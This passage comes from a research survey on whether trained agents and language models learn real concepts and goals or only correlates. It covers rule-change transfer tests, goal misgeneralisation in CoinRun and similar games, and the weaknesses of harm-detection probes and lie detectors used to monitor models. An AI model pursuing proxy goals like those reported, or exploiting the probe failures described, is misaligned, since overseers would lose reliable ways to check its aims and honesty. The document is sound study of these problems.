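Both agents drop by the same amount at first, but B takes ten times as long to recover. B is ahead of the fresh learner for the first 58 games and then falls behind. A researcher would therefore conclude that B's earlier training had helped if the test stopped after 20 games, but that it had hurt if the test stopped after 100.

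Agent A's fast recovery is decent evidence that it kept something useful from the old game. The comparison with a fresh learner makes it less likely that agents of this type learn everything quickly. But A could have picked up a new correlate during those 36 games. To check, the researcher could test A on another variant without further training.

### Early transfer experiments

The first studies of transfer in game-playing networks used methods that are now out of date, but they illustrate these measures well.

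In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues built an agent for Breakout that learns how objects affect each other. It learns rules of the form "if these conditions hold now, this will happen next" and plans backwards from a reward. They trained it on a small version of the game, then tested it on other versions without further training. It scored 36.3 on standard Breakout, 41.4 with the paddle a few pixels higher, and 35.2 with a wall in the middle of the screen. A3C, a leading algorithm of the time that learns a policy directly, scored 11.1 and 8.0 on the two altered versions, even with extra information about the objects.

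The paper gives no score for A3C on standard Breakout, so we can't calculate how far its score initially dropped. The changes were fairly mild, since the ball and paddle behaved as before. The Schema Network could succeed immediately because it never had to revise a rule.

Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, measured immediate performance and relearning using the alternative modes that came with many Atari games. They trained DQN agents on the default mode for 50 million frames, tested them on other modes, and then continued training them on those modes. They also trained new agents from scratch on each mode.

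| Game and change | Default mode | New mode, at once | After 10 million more frames | After 50 million more | Fresh agent, 10 million | Fresh agent, 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, some cars change speed | 31 | 16 | 21 | 31 | 4 | 30 |
| Space Invaders, shields move | 699 | 259 | 618 | 926 | 204 | 754 |
| Breakout, bricks hidden | 73 | 43 | 12 | 69 | 18 | 68 |
| Hero, starts at level 5 | 9,034 | 82 | 221 | 497 | 327 | 1,425 |

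In Freeway and Space Invaders, the earlier training gave agents a big initial advantage, although in Freeway it had almost disappeared by 50 million frames. In Breakout, the first 10 million frames of retraining made agents much worse. In Hero, retrained agents did worse than agents trained from scratch at both later points, though scores varied a lot between runs.

Farebrother and colleagues also trained agents with regularisation, which discourages a network from relying on a few units or on very large weights. In the new Hero mode, these agents at first did almost as badly as the ordinary ones, scoring 117 compared with 82, but after 50 million more frames they averaged 4,105, compared with 497.

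An agent can also relearn quickly because an old habit still works under the new rules. In a Freeway mode with more and faster cars, retrained agents reached 22.5 points after 50 million frames, while agents trained from scratch reached 4.8. Farebrother and colleagues point out that agents rarely earn a reward in this mode, and that the earlier training biases retrained agents towards moving up the screen, where the reward is. This bias can help an agent even if it has learned nothing about traffic.

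When a network is moved between different board games, the games' inputs and moves may also not correspond. In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) used Ludii, a system that describes more than 500 games in a common language. Their networks take in a board and give a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A program matches the inputs that record the same thing in two games, such as the location of the first player's pieces, and copies the weights attached to them. For tests without further training, it sets the weights for unmatched inputs to zero.

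Soemers and colleagues report successful transfer both before and after fine-tuning, including between games with different boards, pieces and ways to win. The program matches the pieces of the old game to those of the new one, so success before fine-tuning shows that some of the old strategy still works, but not that the network can recognise which pieces correspond. The matching also largely ignores differences in the rules, so the network may keep playing in ways that are harmful in the new game.

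### Changing the rules during training

In *NovGrid*, Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) created gridworlds whose rules change partway through training without telling the agent. For example, a yellow key opens a door until a chosen episode, after which only a blue key works. They provide 11 example changes and sort them by their effect on the best solution. A "barrier" makes it longer, a "shortcut" makes it shorter, and a "delta" leaves its length the same.

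The initial drop in score can miss a failure to adapt when a rule change creates a shortcut. If the door no longer needs a key, an agent that still fetches one will score exactly as before, even though it hasn't adapted. Researchers therefore need to compare its score with the best possible score under the new rules as well as with its old one.

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a thesis that builds on NovGrid, describes a version in which lava becomes safe. Before the change, an agent that steps on lava loses a point and the episode ends. The agent can discover the change only by stepping on the lava, which it has learned not to do. A well-trained agent may therefore take longer to find the new route than one that never learned to avoid lava, even though its concept of the old game was more accurate.

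### Language models and hidden rules

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models discover hidden rules over repeated attempts. Its 20 text games have rules that are new or contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while working hard doesn't. A model plays each game five or ten times and may keep records between attempts, but its weights stay the same.

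The benchmark's *learning gain* is the average score in the last three attempts minus the average in the first three (or the last two and first two in the shorter games). The table shows some of the results, with scores adjusted to make the games comparable. The first four models used OpenCode, a program that lets a model run calculations and consult files as it plays.

| Player | Best attempt | Average of all attempts | Learning gain |
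|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, full records of past attempts | 60.9 | 48.2 | 11.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, no memory of past attempts | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Best five people in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |

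Opus 5 without memory serves as the fresh learner, because it starts every attempt with no experience of the game. Its scores didn't improve, so the model's gain when it had full records probably came from what it learned in earlier attempts.

Learning gain can be misleading by itself. A model that worked out the rules during its first attempt and played perfectly throughout would have a gain of zero. The overall scores also combine results from rules that are merely unfamiliar and rules that contradict common sense, so they don't show how much old expectations slow a model down.

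Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people reached higher peak scores than any agent. This comparison favours people, because they picked the highest scorers from 21 to 30 participants in each game, whereas the agents' figures are averages over three runs. Several agents had higher average scores than the best people. The top three people in each game varied their actions more between attempts, while agents more often repeated a strategy that partly worked. The chess players who settled for the smothered mate behaved similarly to the agents.

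A model may also learn a rule and still play badly. In one game about assigning hotel guests to safe rooms, Opus 5 stated the relevant rules correctly but planned poorly and left no safe room for a later guest. On the next attempt, it reserved rooms for the guests who had fewer options.

To find out whether models learn the rules or just remember which choices worked, Li and colleagues compared two versions of the same games. In one, the game was identical on every attempt. In the other, details such as the characters or layout changed between attempts, but the underlying rule didn't. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt in the identical games and by 2.2 in the changing ones. Opus 5's rate of improvement dropped much less, from 4.1 to 3.5. Some of the weaker systems kept choosing the same menu position after the menu had changed. That position had correlated with the right choice,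 like the red door in the corridor.

The software around the model also affects the results. When the details changed, GPT-5.6-SOL's rate of improvement fell from 3.7 to 1.8 with OpenCode but went from 2.5 to 2.7 with Codex, OpenAI's own coding program. The results therefore describe the whole system, including its tools and records, not just the network.

### What does a network build on?

A network that has seen only a few examples of a new task has to guess the rest, and its guesses depend on what it has already learned. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, use this to test whether a network builds on the true state of its world. They call the test an "inductive bias probe", although it looks at predictions after retraining and doesn't read internal activity. For Othello, it works as follows:

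1. The researchers give every board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. They fine-tune the network on 100 move sequences, each with the label of the board it leads to.
3. They record the network's predictions for other sequences.
4. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels, starting from the original network each time.

If the network bases its predictions on the board, it should always make the same prediction for two sequences that lead to the same board, and often make different predictions for sequences that lead to different boards. Vafa and colleagues score each property on a scale where 0 means no better than an uninformative model and 1 means perfect.

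A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for one with no Othello training. The trained network's top choice of move was legal 99.9% of the time, but its Othello training hadn't made it more likely to rely on the state of the board when it learned something new.

This seems hard to reconcile with the Othello networks whose board representations researchers could read and edit. Part of the explanation may be that predicting random labels is an unnatural task. A network that represents the board well might reasonably give similar predictions for two boards that differ by one disc, which would lower its second score. The first score is harder to explain this way, because the order of the moves shouldn't matter if the board is the same.

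The trained network did much better on more natural tasks. When Vafa and colleagues retrained it to say which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the network with no Othello training. This gain suggests that the network had learned a lot about the board that it could reuse, even though its guesses from 100 examples didn't follow the board reliably.

The network was also more likely to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues suggest that it keeps enough of the board to predict the next move. This is plausible, since it was trained to do that, but boards with the same legal moves probably resemble each other in other ways.

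They ran a similar test on planets. A transformer trained on 10 million simulated sequences could predict orbits almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which according to Newton is proportional to

m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub> / r²,

where m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the two masses and r is the distance between them. When they searched for a formula that fitted the network's predictions, they got a different and meaningless one for each of five samples, such as cos(cos(2.19m<sub>1</sub>)). A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time, so the examples contained enough information.

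Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relied on heuristics specific to each task. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific explanation in *From Kepler to Newton*. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring positions, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise in training to make the predictions more stable. They also varied how many past positions the network could see.

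With 100 past positions, probes could read the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two past positions, the force was almost perfectly readable (0.999) and the ellipse less so (about 0.9). A standard approximation helps to explain the second result. If **r**(t) is the planet's position and **a**(t) its acceleration due to gravity, then over a short time step Δt,

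**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) + **a**(t)Δt².

A network given only two positions has to compute the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. With a hundred positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse and extend it, which gave more accurate predictions in these experiments.

A network that fits ellipses tracks something real about its world, even though it doesn't build on Newton's law. But what it learned should be less useful if the rules change. If a second star started pulling on the planet, the orbit would no longer be an ellipse, but the first star's pull would still follow the same law. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would generalise better to unfamiliar situations, but they didn't test this. Neither network could predict the second star's arrival, so the fairest comparison would be how many new examples each one needs before its predictions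 are accurate again.

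## Can a changed game show what an agent is trying to achieve?

A chess player can track every piece correctly and still pursue the wrong goal. The experiments so far mostly tested concepts of fact, such as what is on a square or what a move does. A rule change can also test an agent's goal, but this is harder because each move depends on both the goal and what the agent expects to work. A mistake about either can lead to the same move.

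### Material as a guide to winning

The goal of chess is checkmate. Players also count material, the combined value of their pieces, because the side with more usually wins. Beginners learn that a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. These values help players decide which pieces to trade, but they are only a guide to winning, and they depend on the rules.

Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, trained AlphaZero from scratch on standard chess and on nine variants that each change one rule. To estimate what the pieces were worth, they had AlphaZero play 10,000 fast games of each variant against itself and fitted the formula

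predicted result = tanh(w<sub>0</sub> + Σ w<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub>).

Here d<sub>i</sub> is how many more pieces of type *i* the player has than the opponent, and the result is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Dividing each weight w<sub>i</sub> by the pawn's weight gives the piece's value in pawns.

| Game | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
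| Torpedo: pawns can always advance two squares | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-sideways: pawns can also step sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

Giving up a knight for two pawns loses about one pawn of value in standard chess but gains 0.2 of a pawn in Pawn-sideways, where AlphaZero often made such exchanges. A queen is worth 3.1 knights in standard chess and 3.3 in Pawn-sideways, so most of the change comes from stronger pawns, and the other pieces haven't necessarily become weaker.

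Another variant shows that AlphaZero values material only as a means to winning. In Self-capture chess, players may capture their own pieces, and AlphaZero did so in 52.5% of games, usually giving up a pawn. About 1% of these captures removed its own queen, mostly for no reason in positions it was already winning. An agent that valued material for its own sake would have kept the queen, but AlphaZero was rewarded only for the result of the game, so once a win was safe, keeping the queen earned it nothing more.

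### When material loses games

In antichess, a player wins by losing all their pieces, and must capture whenever possible. Suppose an agent trained on standard chess reads these rules and still tries to protect its queen. It may value material for its own sake, or it may be trying to win with a strategy that no longer works.

Gu and Yuan, in *EngineLab*, measured how much such guides depend on the rules. They built simple chess programs that judge positions by different combinations of 11 features, such as material and king safety, and entered them in tournaments. tianyi-gu's *EngineLab* repository lists seven games: standard chess, Chess960, atomic chess, antichess, Horde and two games that add a new way to win. The importance of a feature is its Banzhaf index, which is the average change in score from adding the feature to each possible combination of the others:

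B(f) = average over all sets S without f of [score(S and f) − score(S)].

Six of the 11 features had a positive index in some games and a negative one in others, and the top-ranked feature differed in five of the seven games. The programs search only a few moves ahead, so the ranking could differ for stronger players.

Gu and Yuan also asked GPT-4o, a language model now several generations old, to predict the rankings from descriptions of the rules. The agreement was τ = 0.08, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. If there were no ties, GPT-4o put about 54% of pairs of features in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Gu and Yuan attribute the low agreement to overgeneralisation from standard chess, but random guesses would give a similar score. Comparing GPT-4o's ranking for each variant with the correct ranking for standard chess would help to distinguish these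 explanations.

Their learning experiments are more relevant to the agent that protects its queen. Starting a learner with what it had found in another game helped when the two games were similar, but reliably hurt when the first game had an inverted objective. The algorithm they describe, EXP3, tries strategies and shifts towards the ones that earn more. Such an algorithm assigns no value to material itself, but it can still start with the wrong strategies and need time to replace them.

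A small calculation shows how similar the two kinds of agent can look. Suppose an agent cares only about winning, and standard chess has taught it that an extra knight raises its chance of winning by 20 percentage points. In antichess the knight lowers it by 20 points, and each game of practice removes 2% of the remaining error. After *n* games, the agent's estimate is

−20 + 40 × 0.98<sup>n</sup>.

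The agent seeks knights for the first 34 games, while the estimate stays positive, and then stops. A second agent makes the same estimates but also values owning a knight as much as a 30-percentage-point increase in its chance of winning. It seeks knights in the first 34 games and in every game after that.

Practice therefore separates these two agents, but only because it changes their expectations without changing their goals. This may be roughly true of a program that plans with a separate statement of the goal. But when reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's whole network, more training can also change what the agent pursues. If the agent then stops collecting knights, the researcher can't tell whether its expectations or its goal changed.

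Two other tests need no practice. The first puts the agent so close to the end of the game that it doesn't need a guide. In antichess, it might have one pawn left that it could move to a square where the opponent must capture it. An agent that knows the rule and can look one reply ahead should make that move if it wants to win. The second offers material when the result is already certain, as in AlphaZero's winning positions. In both tests, giving up material is more informative than keeping it, because an agent that keeps it may just be acting from habit, as language models seem to do in atomic chess.

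### Coins, keys and shields

Most experiments on learned goals use simpler games than chess. They test for *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent placed in new conditions competently pursues something that was only correlated with the intended goal in training.

The best-known example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and earns 10 points by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always beside the wall at the right end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

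*CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, trained an agent in the same way on 100,000 levels and found that it collected the moved coin in 59.13% of tests. However, an agent running to the right often touches the coin by accident, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50% of tests. The trained agent's small advantage may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. We can therefore infer little about an agent's goal from its success rate unless we estimate how often an agent without that goal would succeed.

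The original researchers also made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent had learned to move right or to reach the wall. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there, which is strong evidence that the wall was not its destination.

But another part of the same agent had learned something different. PPO trains an "actor", which chooses moves, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was present made no clear difference. So a researcher who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

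Keys and Chests, from the same study, is closer to the chess example because a key is only a means to a reward. Each key opens one chest, and the agent is rewarded only for opening chests. The agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where nearly every key was useful. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. The paper describes this behaviour but doesn't report how often it occurred.

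Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why training hardly discourages an agent from valuing keys as well as opening chests. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, such an agent collects keys a little too early but still opens the chests eventually. With 10 keys and 3 chests, its interest in keys becomes obvious because it makes long detours for keys it can't use.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect with shields. Their agents gained a point for each apple and lost one when a monster hit them. Shields protected them but gave no points. One agent was trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, and tested on 200-step episodes. After the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which had also trained in periods without monsters, behaved almost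 exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

For some networks, there may be no answer to whether the agent valued keys and shields or had an outdated estimate of their usefulness. The question makes sense if the agent calculates the value of a key from the value of opening a chest. But a network that has only learned to move towards keys in certain situations may contain no separate estimate to update. Removing all the chests would partly test this, since an agent that calculates what keys are for should then stop seeking them.

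### A different goal or a lost ability?

An agent can also fail because the new conditions have broken its skills. Shah and colleagues therefore call a failure goal misgeneralisation only if the agent could do the intended task well after a little tuning and its behaviour fits some other goal. They don't require the agent to represent that goal internally.

One of their examples shows both kinds of failure. An agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that it doesn't know, and in training it often has a partner that visits them in the right order. When the researchers substituted a partner that used a wrong order, the agent kept following it and lost points, doing far worse than random play. It could have noticed the problem, because its input included its past reward. Even so, following the partner took skill and fit a clear goal. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view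 upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which showed neither skill nor a clear goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses probabilities to make this distinction. The researchers compare how likely an agent's path through a small grid would be if the agent were heading for some square with how likely it would be if the agent were following a fixed policy with no target. They calculate a 0.9999 probability that an agent that went to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and a 0.07 probability for a different agent that got stuck after the starting position changed.

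An agent that went to the correct square also scored 0.9999, so this number shows only that the behaviour has some aim. To infer which one, the researcher calculates

P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal).

Researchers can identify an agent's goal only if it is on their list of possible goals. In this grid, the list was every accessible square, but for CoinRun someone has to think of including "move right".

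Papers don't always distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a lost ability. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place. Because the tree was readable, the researchers could tell before testing that the agent hadn't learned the general task. When they moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, but by Shah and colleagues' definition it looks more like a lost ability. Retraining with random positions fixed the problem.

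### Was the reward right?

Agents that play the Atari game Kangaroo tend to fight monkeys instead of climbing to the baby kangaroo. Blüml and colleagues cite this as a mismatch between agents' goals and people's goals.

The mismatch in Kangaroo differs from the one in CoinRun, where the reward was correct. Kangaroo gives points for punching monkeys, so an agent that fights may be doing exactly what its training rewarded. In their work on SCoBots, Delfosse and colleagues therefore treat Kangaroo as a game with a badly defined objective. When they added a reward based on the distance to the joey, the agents completed the level in every test.

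In the earlier Atari results, agents scored zero in the version without monkeys, even when they trained on it. This doesn't show that they preferred fighting monkeys to reaching the joey, because they probably never found the way up. In the *HackAtari* experiments, Delfosse and colleagues also let agents start on a random floor, sometimes close to the joey, and the agents then learned to reach it.

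A faulty reward can also turn a means into an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an earlier experiment in which agents played Montezuma's Revenge for a reward that another program had learned to estimate. To complete the level, the agent had to climb a ladder and get a key. The learned reward was also high in situations where success seemed likely, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The mistake was in the reward, and a better agent would have made the same choice, even though it looked as if the agent had mistaken the ladder for the goal.

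### Inside a maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* examines one of the maze agents from the CoinRun study. In training, the mouse's cheese was always in a 5×5 area at the top right of the maze. The researchers then put the cheese elsewhere and studied about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner.

The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. Using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the square where the paths divide, the researchers correctly predicted the outcome 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was closer in a straight line on the screen, even after they accounted for the length of the path.

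This behaviour had several possible explanations. A mouse that walks past distant cheese may not detect it, or may detect it and still go to the corner. When the mouse does reach the cheese, its path might depend on some other feature of the maze.

Examining the network's internal activity narrowed the possibilities. A layer about halfway through has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activity, and 11 of them marked the cheese's location. The researchers replaced the activity in these 11 channels with activity from another maze. When the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the mouse's most likely move at the dividing square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. These channels therefore affect the mouse's path, mainly through what they encode about the cheese's location.

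The researchers could also redirect the mouse by setting one of the 32,768 activity values to a high number. The mouse then often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels helped only slightly, and moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

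These edits changed where the network located the cheese but didn't give it a new goal. When the researchers subtracted the activity pattern that cheese produces, the mouse often behaved as if there were no cheese. Adding more of the pattern didn't make the mouse seek cheese more often, so the pattern's strength doesn't simply control how strongly the mouse pursues cheese.

The mouse sometimes ignored the false location even though the researchers had inserted a strong signal there. Failing to detect the cheese is therefore probably not the only reason it goes to the corner, although the unedited channels may have contradicted the inserted signal. A direct test would compare the cheese signal in mazes where the mouse fetches the cheese with the signal in mazes where it doesn't.

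### Which goal did the training teach?

In another maze from the CoinRun study, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 tests. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation if the agent was meant to collect lines. That condition matters because, as with the coin and the door in the corridor, training rewarded both goals equally, whether the agent was pursuing lines or yellow objects. Nothing in the training made the designer's intended goal the correct one.

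The shield agent, by contrast, had the information it needed to tell apples from shields, because in training apples earned points and shields never did. But it lost very little by valuing both.

Brown and Young studied how an agent's whole training history shapes its later choices. Many of their maze agents trained for 3 million steps on one object and then another 3 million on a second. They often still preferred the first object's colour or shape after the second stage. The second-stage mazes contained only the new object, so an agent lost nothing by keeping its old preference. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of training could therefore change their final preferences.

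Brown and Young could predict many of these preferences with a model that tracks only a few numbers, which represent how strongly the agent is drawn to each feature. The model simulates how training would change these numbers, and it also worked for types of training history that they hadn't used to fit it. Such predictions could help researchers choose tests by suggesting which unintended goals an agent is most likely to have learned.

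Even with a good list of possible goals, the CoinRun result is hard to interpret, because the agent may be looking for the coin but recognise it only beside a wall, where it always was in training. It would then run past a coin in the middle of the level, just as an agent that only moves right would. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts in four variants. The researchers have tried the first two, and the others are possible next steps.

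| Variant | Moves right | Seeks the end wall | Seeks the coin, but recognises it only beside a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is in the middle of the level | Passes it | Passes it | Passes it |
| The end wall is permeable | Goes through | Stops at the wall | No clear prediction |
| The level splits into two similar branches, both ending at a wall, with the coin in one | Takes either | Takes either | Takes the branch with the coin |
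| The agent starts near the right wall, with the coin beside the left wall | Goes right | Goes to the right wall | Goes left |

The two branches would be especially useful because they keep the coin in familiar surroundings and both lead right, so a habit of moving right wouldn't favour either. The agent must be able to see both ends before it chooses, and the researchers should swap the branches between tests in case it prefers the upper one. If it chose the coin's branch nearly every time, its behaviour in the original test would look like a failure to recognise the coin. If it chose each branch about half the time, it could still be failing to recognise the coin, even beside a wall. A probe for the coin's position could then show whether that information reaches the part of the network that chooses the move.

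## Can the same test be used on value concepts in language models?

A language model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb may represent the harm that bombs do, or it may only react to the word "bomb". This is the CoinRun problem with harm in place of the coin, and changing the situation could again separate the two explanations. But values shouldn't change with the rules the way chess moves do.

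When a rule of chess changes, the verdict on a move should change with it. Taking a free knight can be a blunder in atomic chess because the rules determine what counts as a blunder. Suppose a story contains a red liquid that burns skin, so pouring it on someone harms them. If the writer changes the liquid so that it heals wounds, the model should stop classifying pouring it on someone as harmful. If the writer instead declares that cruelty is good in this kingdom, the model should report that people there approve of burning strangers, but still judge that burning them is wrong.

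A test of value concepts therefore has to vary facts, stated norms and wording separately:

| What changes | Example | What happens to the victim? | What do local people approve of? | Is it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | The liquid heals skin instead of burning it | New answer | Perhaps a new answer | New answer |
| Stated norm | The king declares that burning strangers is good | Same answer | New answer | Same answer |
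| Wording | The narrator calls the liquid "venom" instead of "balm" | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |

The psychologist Turiel similarly distinguished moral from conventional wrongs partly by whether they depend on authority, as Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) explain in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. A teacher can make it acceptable to wear pyjamas to school, but not to hit another child. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) likewise holds that people come to see their most deeply held moral norms as unconditional.

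A stated norm can still change the facts. If everyone in a village greets friends with insults, insults there may hurt nobody. The test scenario therefore has to include a victim who still suffers and objects. The table is also based on the assumption that declaring something good doesn't make it good. Some moral relativists would disagree and wouldn't consider the model's adopting the king's view a failure.

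### Do harm probes detect harm?

Developers of AI agents increasingly use probes to catch harmful requests before an agent acts on them. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on one set of harmful prompts and one set of harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same sets.

The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They also had it rephrase these harmless versions. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions.

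| Model | Original prompts | Harmless content, same phrasing | Harmless content, new phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

An accuracy of 20.6% in the third column means that the probe classified about 79% of the harmless prompts as harmful. Individual words also caused errors. The probes wrongly flagged harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process" 40–80% of the time.

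Harmful content and a particular style nearly always went together in the training data, like the coin and the red door, so the probes could classify most examples by style alone. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached 84–100% accuracy on the original kinds of prompt.

Wang and colleagues also report that probes fail on unfamiliar sets of harmful requests. One probe detected only 0.5% of the requests in HarmBench, although it correctly classified 94.6% of the harmless prompts in another new set. The low detection rate may exaggerate the problem, because a probe that labels nearly everything harmless may still give harmful requests higher scores than harmless ones. If so, a lower threshold would catch many of the harmful requests.

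A measure called AUC avoids this issue. It is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites an earlier study in which AUC fell moderately, by 0.08–0.16, on unfamiliar datasets.

David and Fomin improved the probes by adding an instruction after the user's message that told the model to classify it. Compared with no instruction, this raised AUC on unfamiliar datasets in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, with average gains of up to about 4 points. But for two of the three models, telling the model to sort messages into unexplained classes "A" and "B" worked as well as naming the classes "malicious" and "benign". The higher AUC therefore doesn't show that the probe detects harm, and they don't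 claim that it does.

None of this shows that the models themselves lack a concept of harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether the original prompts were safe, the models were right 96.5–100% of the time. But style and content agree in those prompts, so asking about the bread prompts would have been a much better test of whether the models' judgement follows the content.

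### Lessons from truth probes

Truth is easier to test than harm because simple factual statements have clear answers. It is also closely connected to the value of honesty, since a model needs some grasp of what is true to be honest.

Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2023 that early truth probes trained on ordinary statements didn't work on statements containing "not". For example, a probe might have learned that "Paris" and "France" belong together, and so would call "Paris is not in France" true.

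In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built datasets to separate truth from such correlates. In simple statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the likelihood a language model assigned to the text. In the negated versions the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is a likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" even though it makes the statement false. Probes trained to recognise likely text did worse than chance at identifying true statements on some of the datasets where truth and likelihood conflict. Truth probes also transferred well between topics. In the two larger models, probes trained on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean.

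They then edited the network's activity to make it treat false statements as true. Let D be the probability of the answer "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". The effect of an edit is

(D<sub>edited</sub> − D<sub>false</sub>) / (D<sub>true</sub> − D<sub>false</sub>),

where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the network accepts the false statement as confidently as a true one. In LLaMA-2-13B, a direction found from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85. This is strong evidence that the direction affects the answer, but a direction found from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70. The test statements were ordinary Spanish translations, for which truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95. Repeating the edits on negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, would do much more to show which of the two the network was using.

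In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained probes on simple statements at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The probes ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards in layers 4 to 10, but ranked them well in the middle layers. The network apparently computes whether the place names go together before it processes "not". Truth directions were less reliable when checking a statement took several steps, such as counting cities. According to Poulis and colleagues, a 2025 study found that truth directions carry over well to simple logical transformations but less well to general knowledge questions.

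*Represented but misread* (2026) found a similar problem with "not" in two models trained only to predict text. A probe trained on their activity for simple statements ranked negated statements the wrong way round. Other probes recovered the right answer almost perfectly, yet the models answered "False" to nearly everything until further training fixed this.

In *Social Priors* (2026), one direction fitted on the original Qwen3-32B separated true from false statements in a new set of 200 in each of 15 models, with a median AUC of 0.96. Fitting it on both ordinary and negated statements probably helped.

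The toughest test so far comes from von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three models answer factual questions both normally and in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then placed both answers after the same role-play instructions, so a probe could no longer identify the false answer from the instructions. In three further tests, the true answer was the less likely one, contradicted the belief of the character, or broke a formatting instruction. These are some of the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

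| What the probe learned from | Each answer with its own instructions | Same role-play instructions | Truth is unlikely | Truth contradicts the character | Truth breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Role-played deception | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| True and false statements | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
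| The same plus orders to answer wrongly, and one more topic | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

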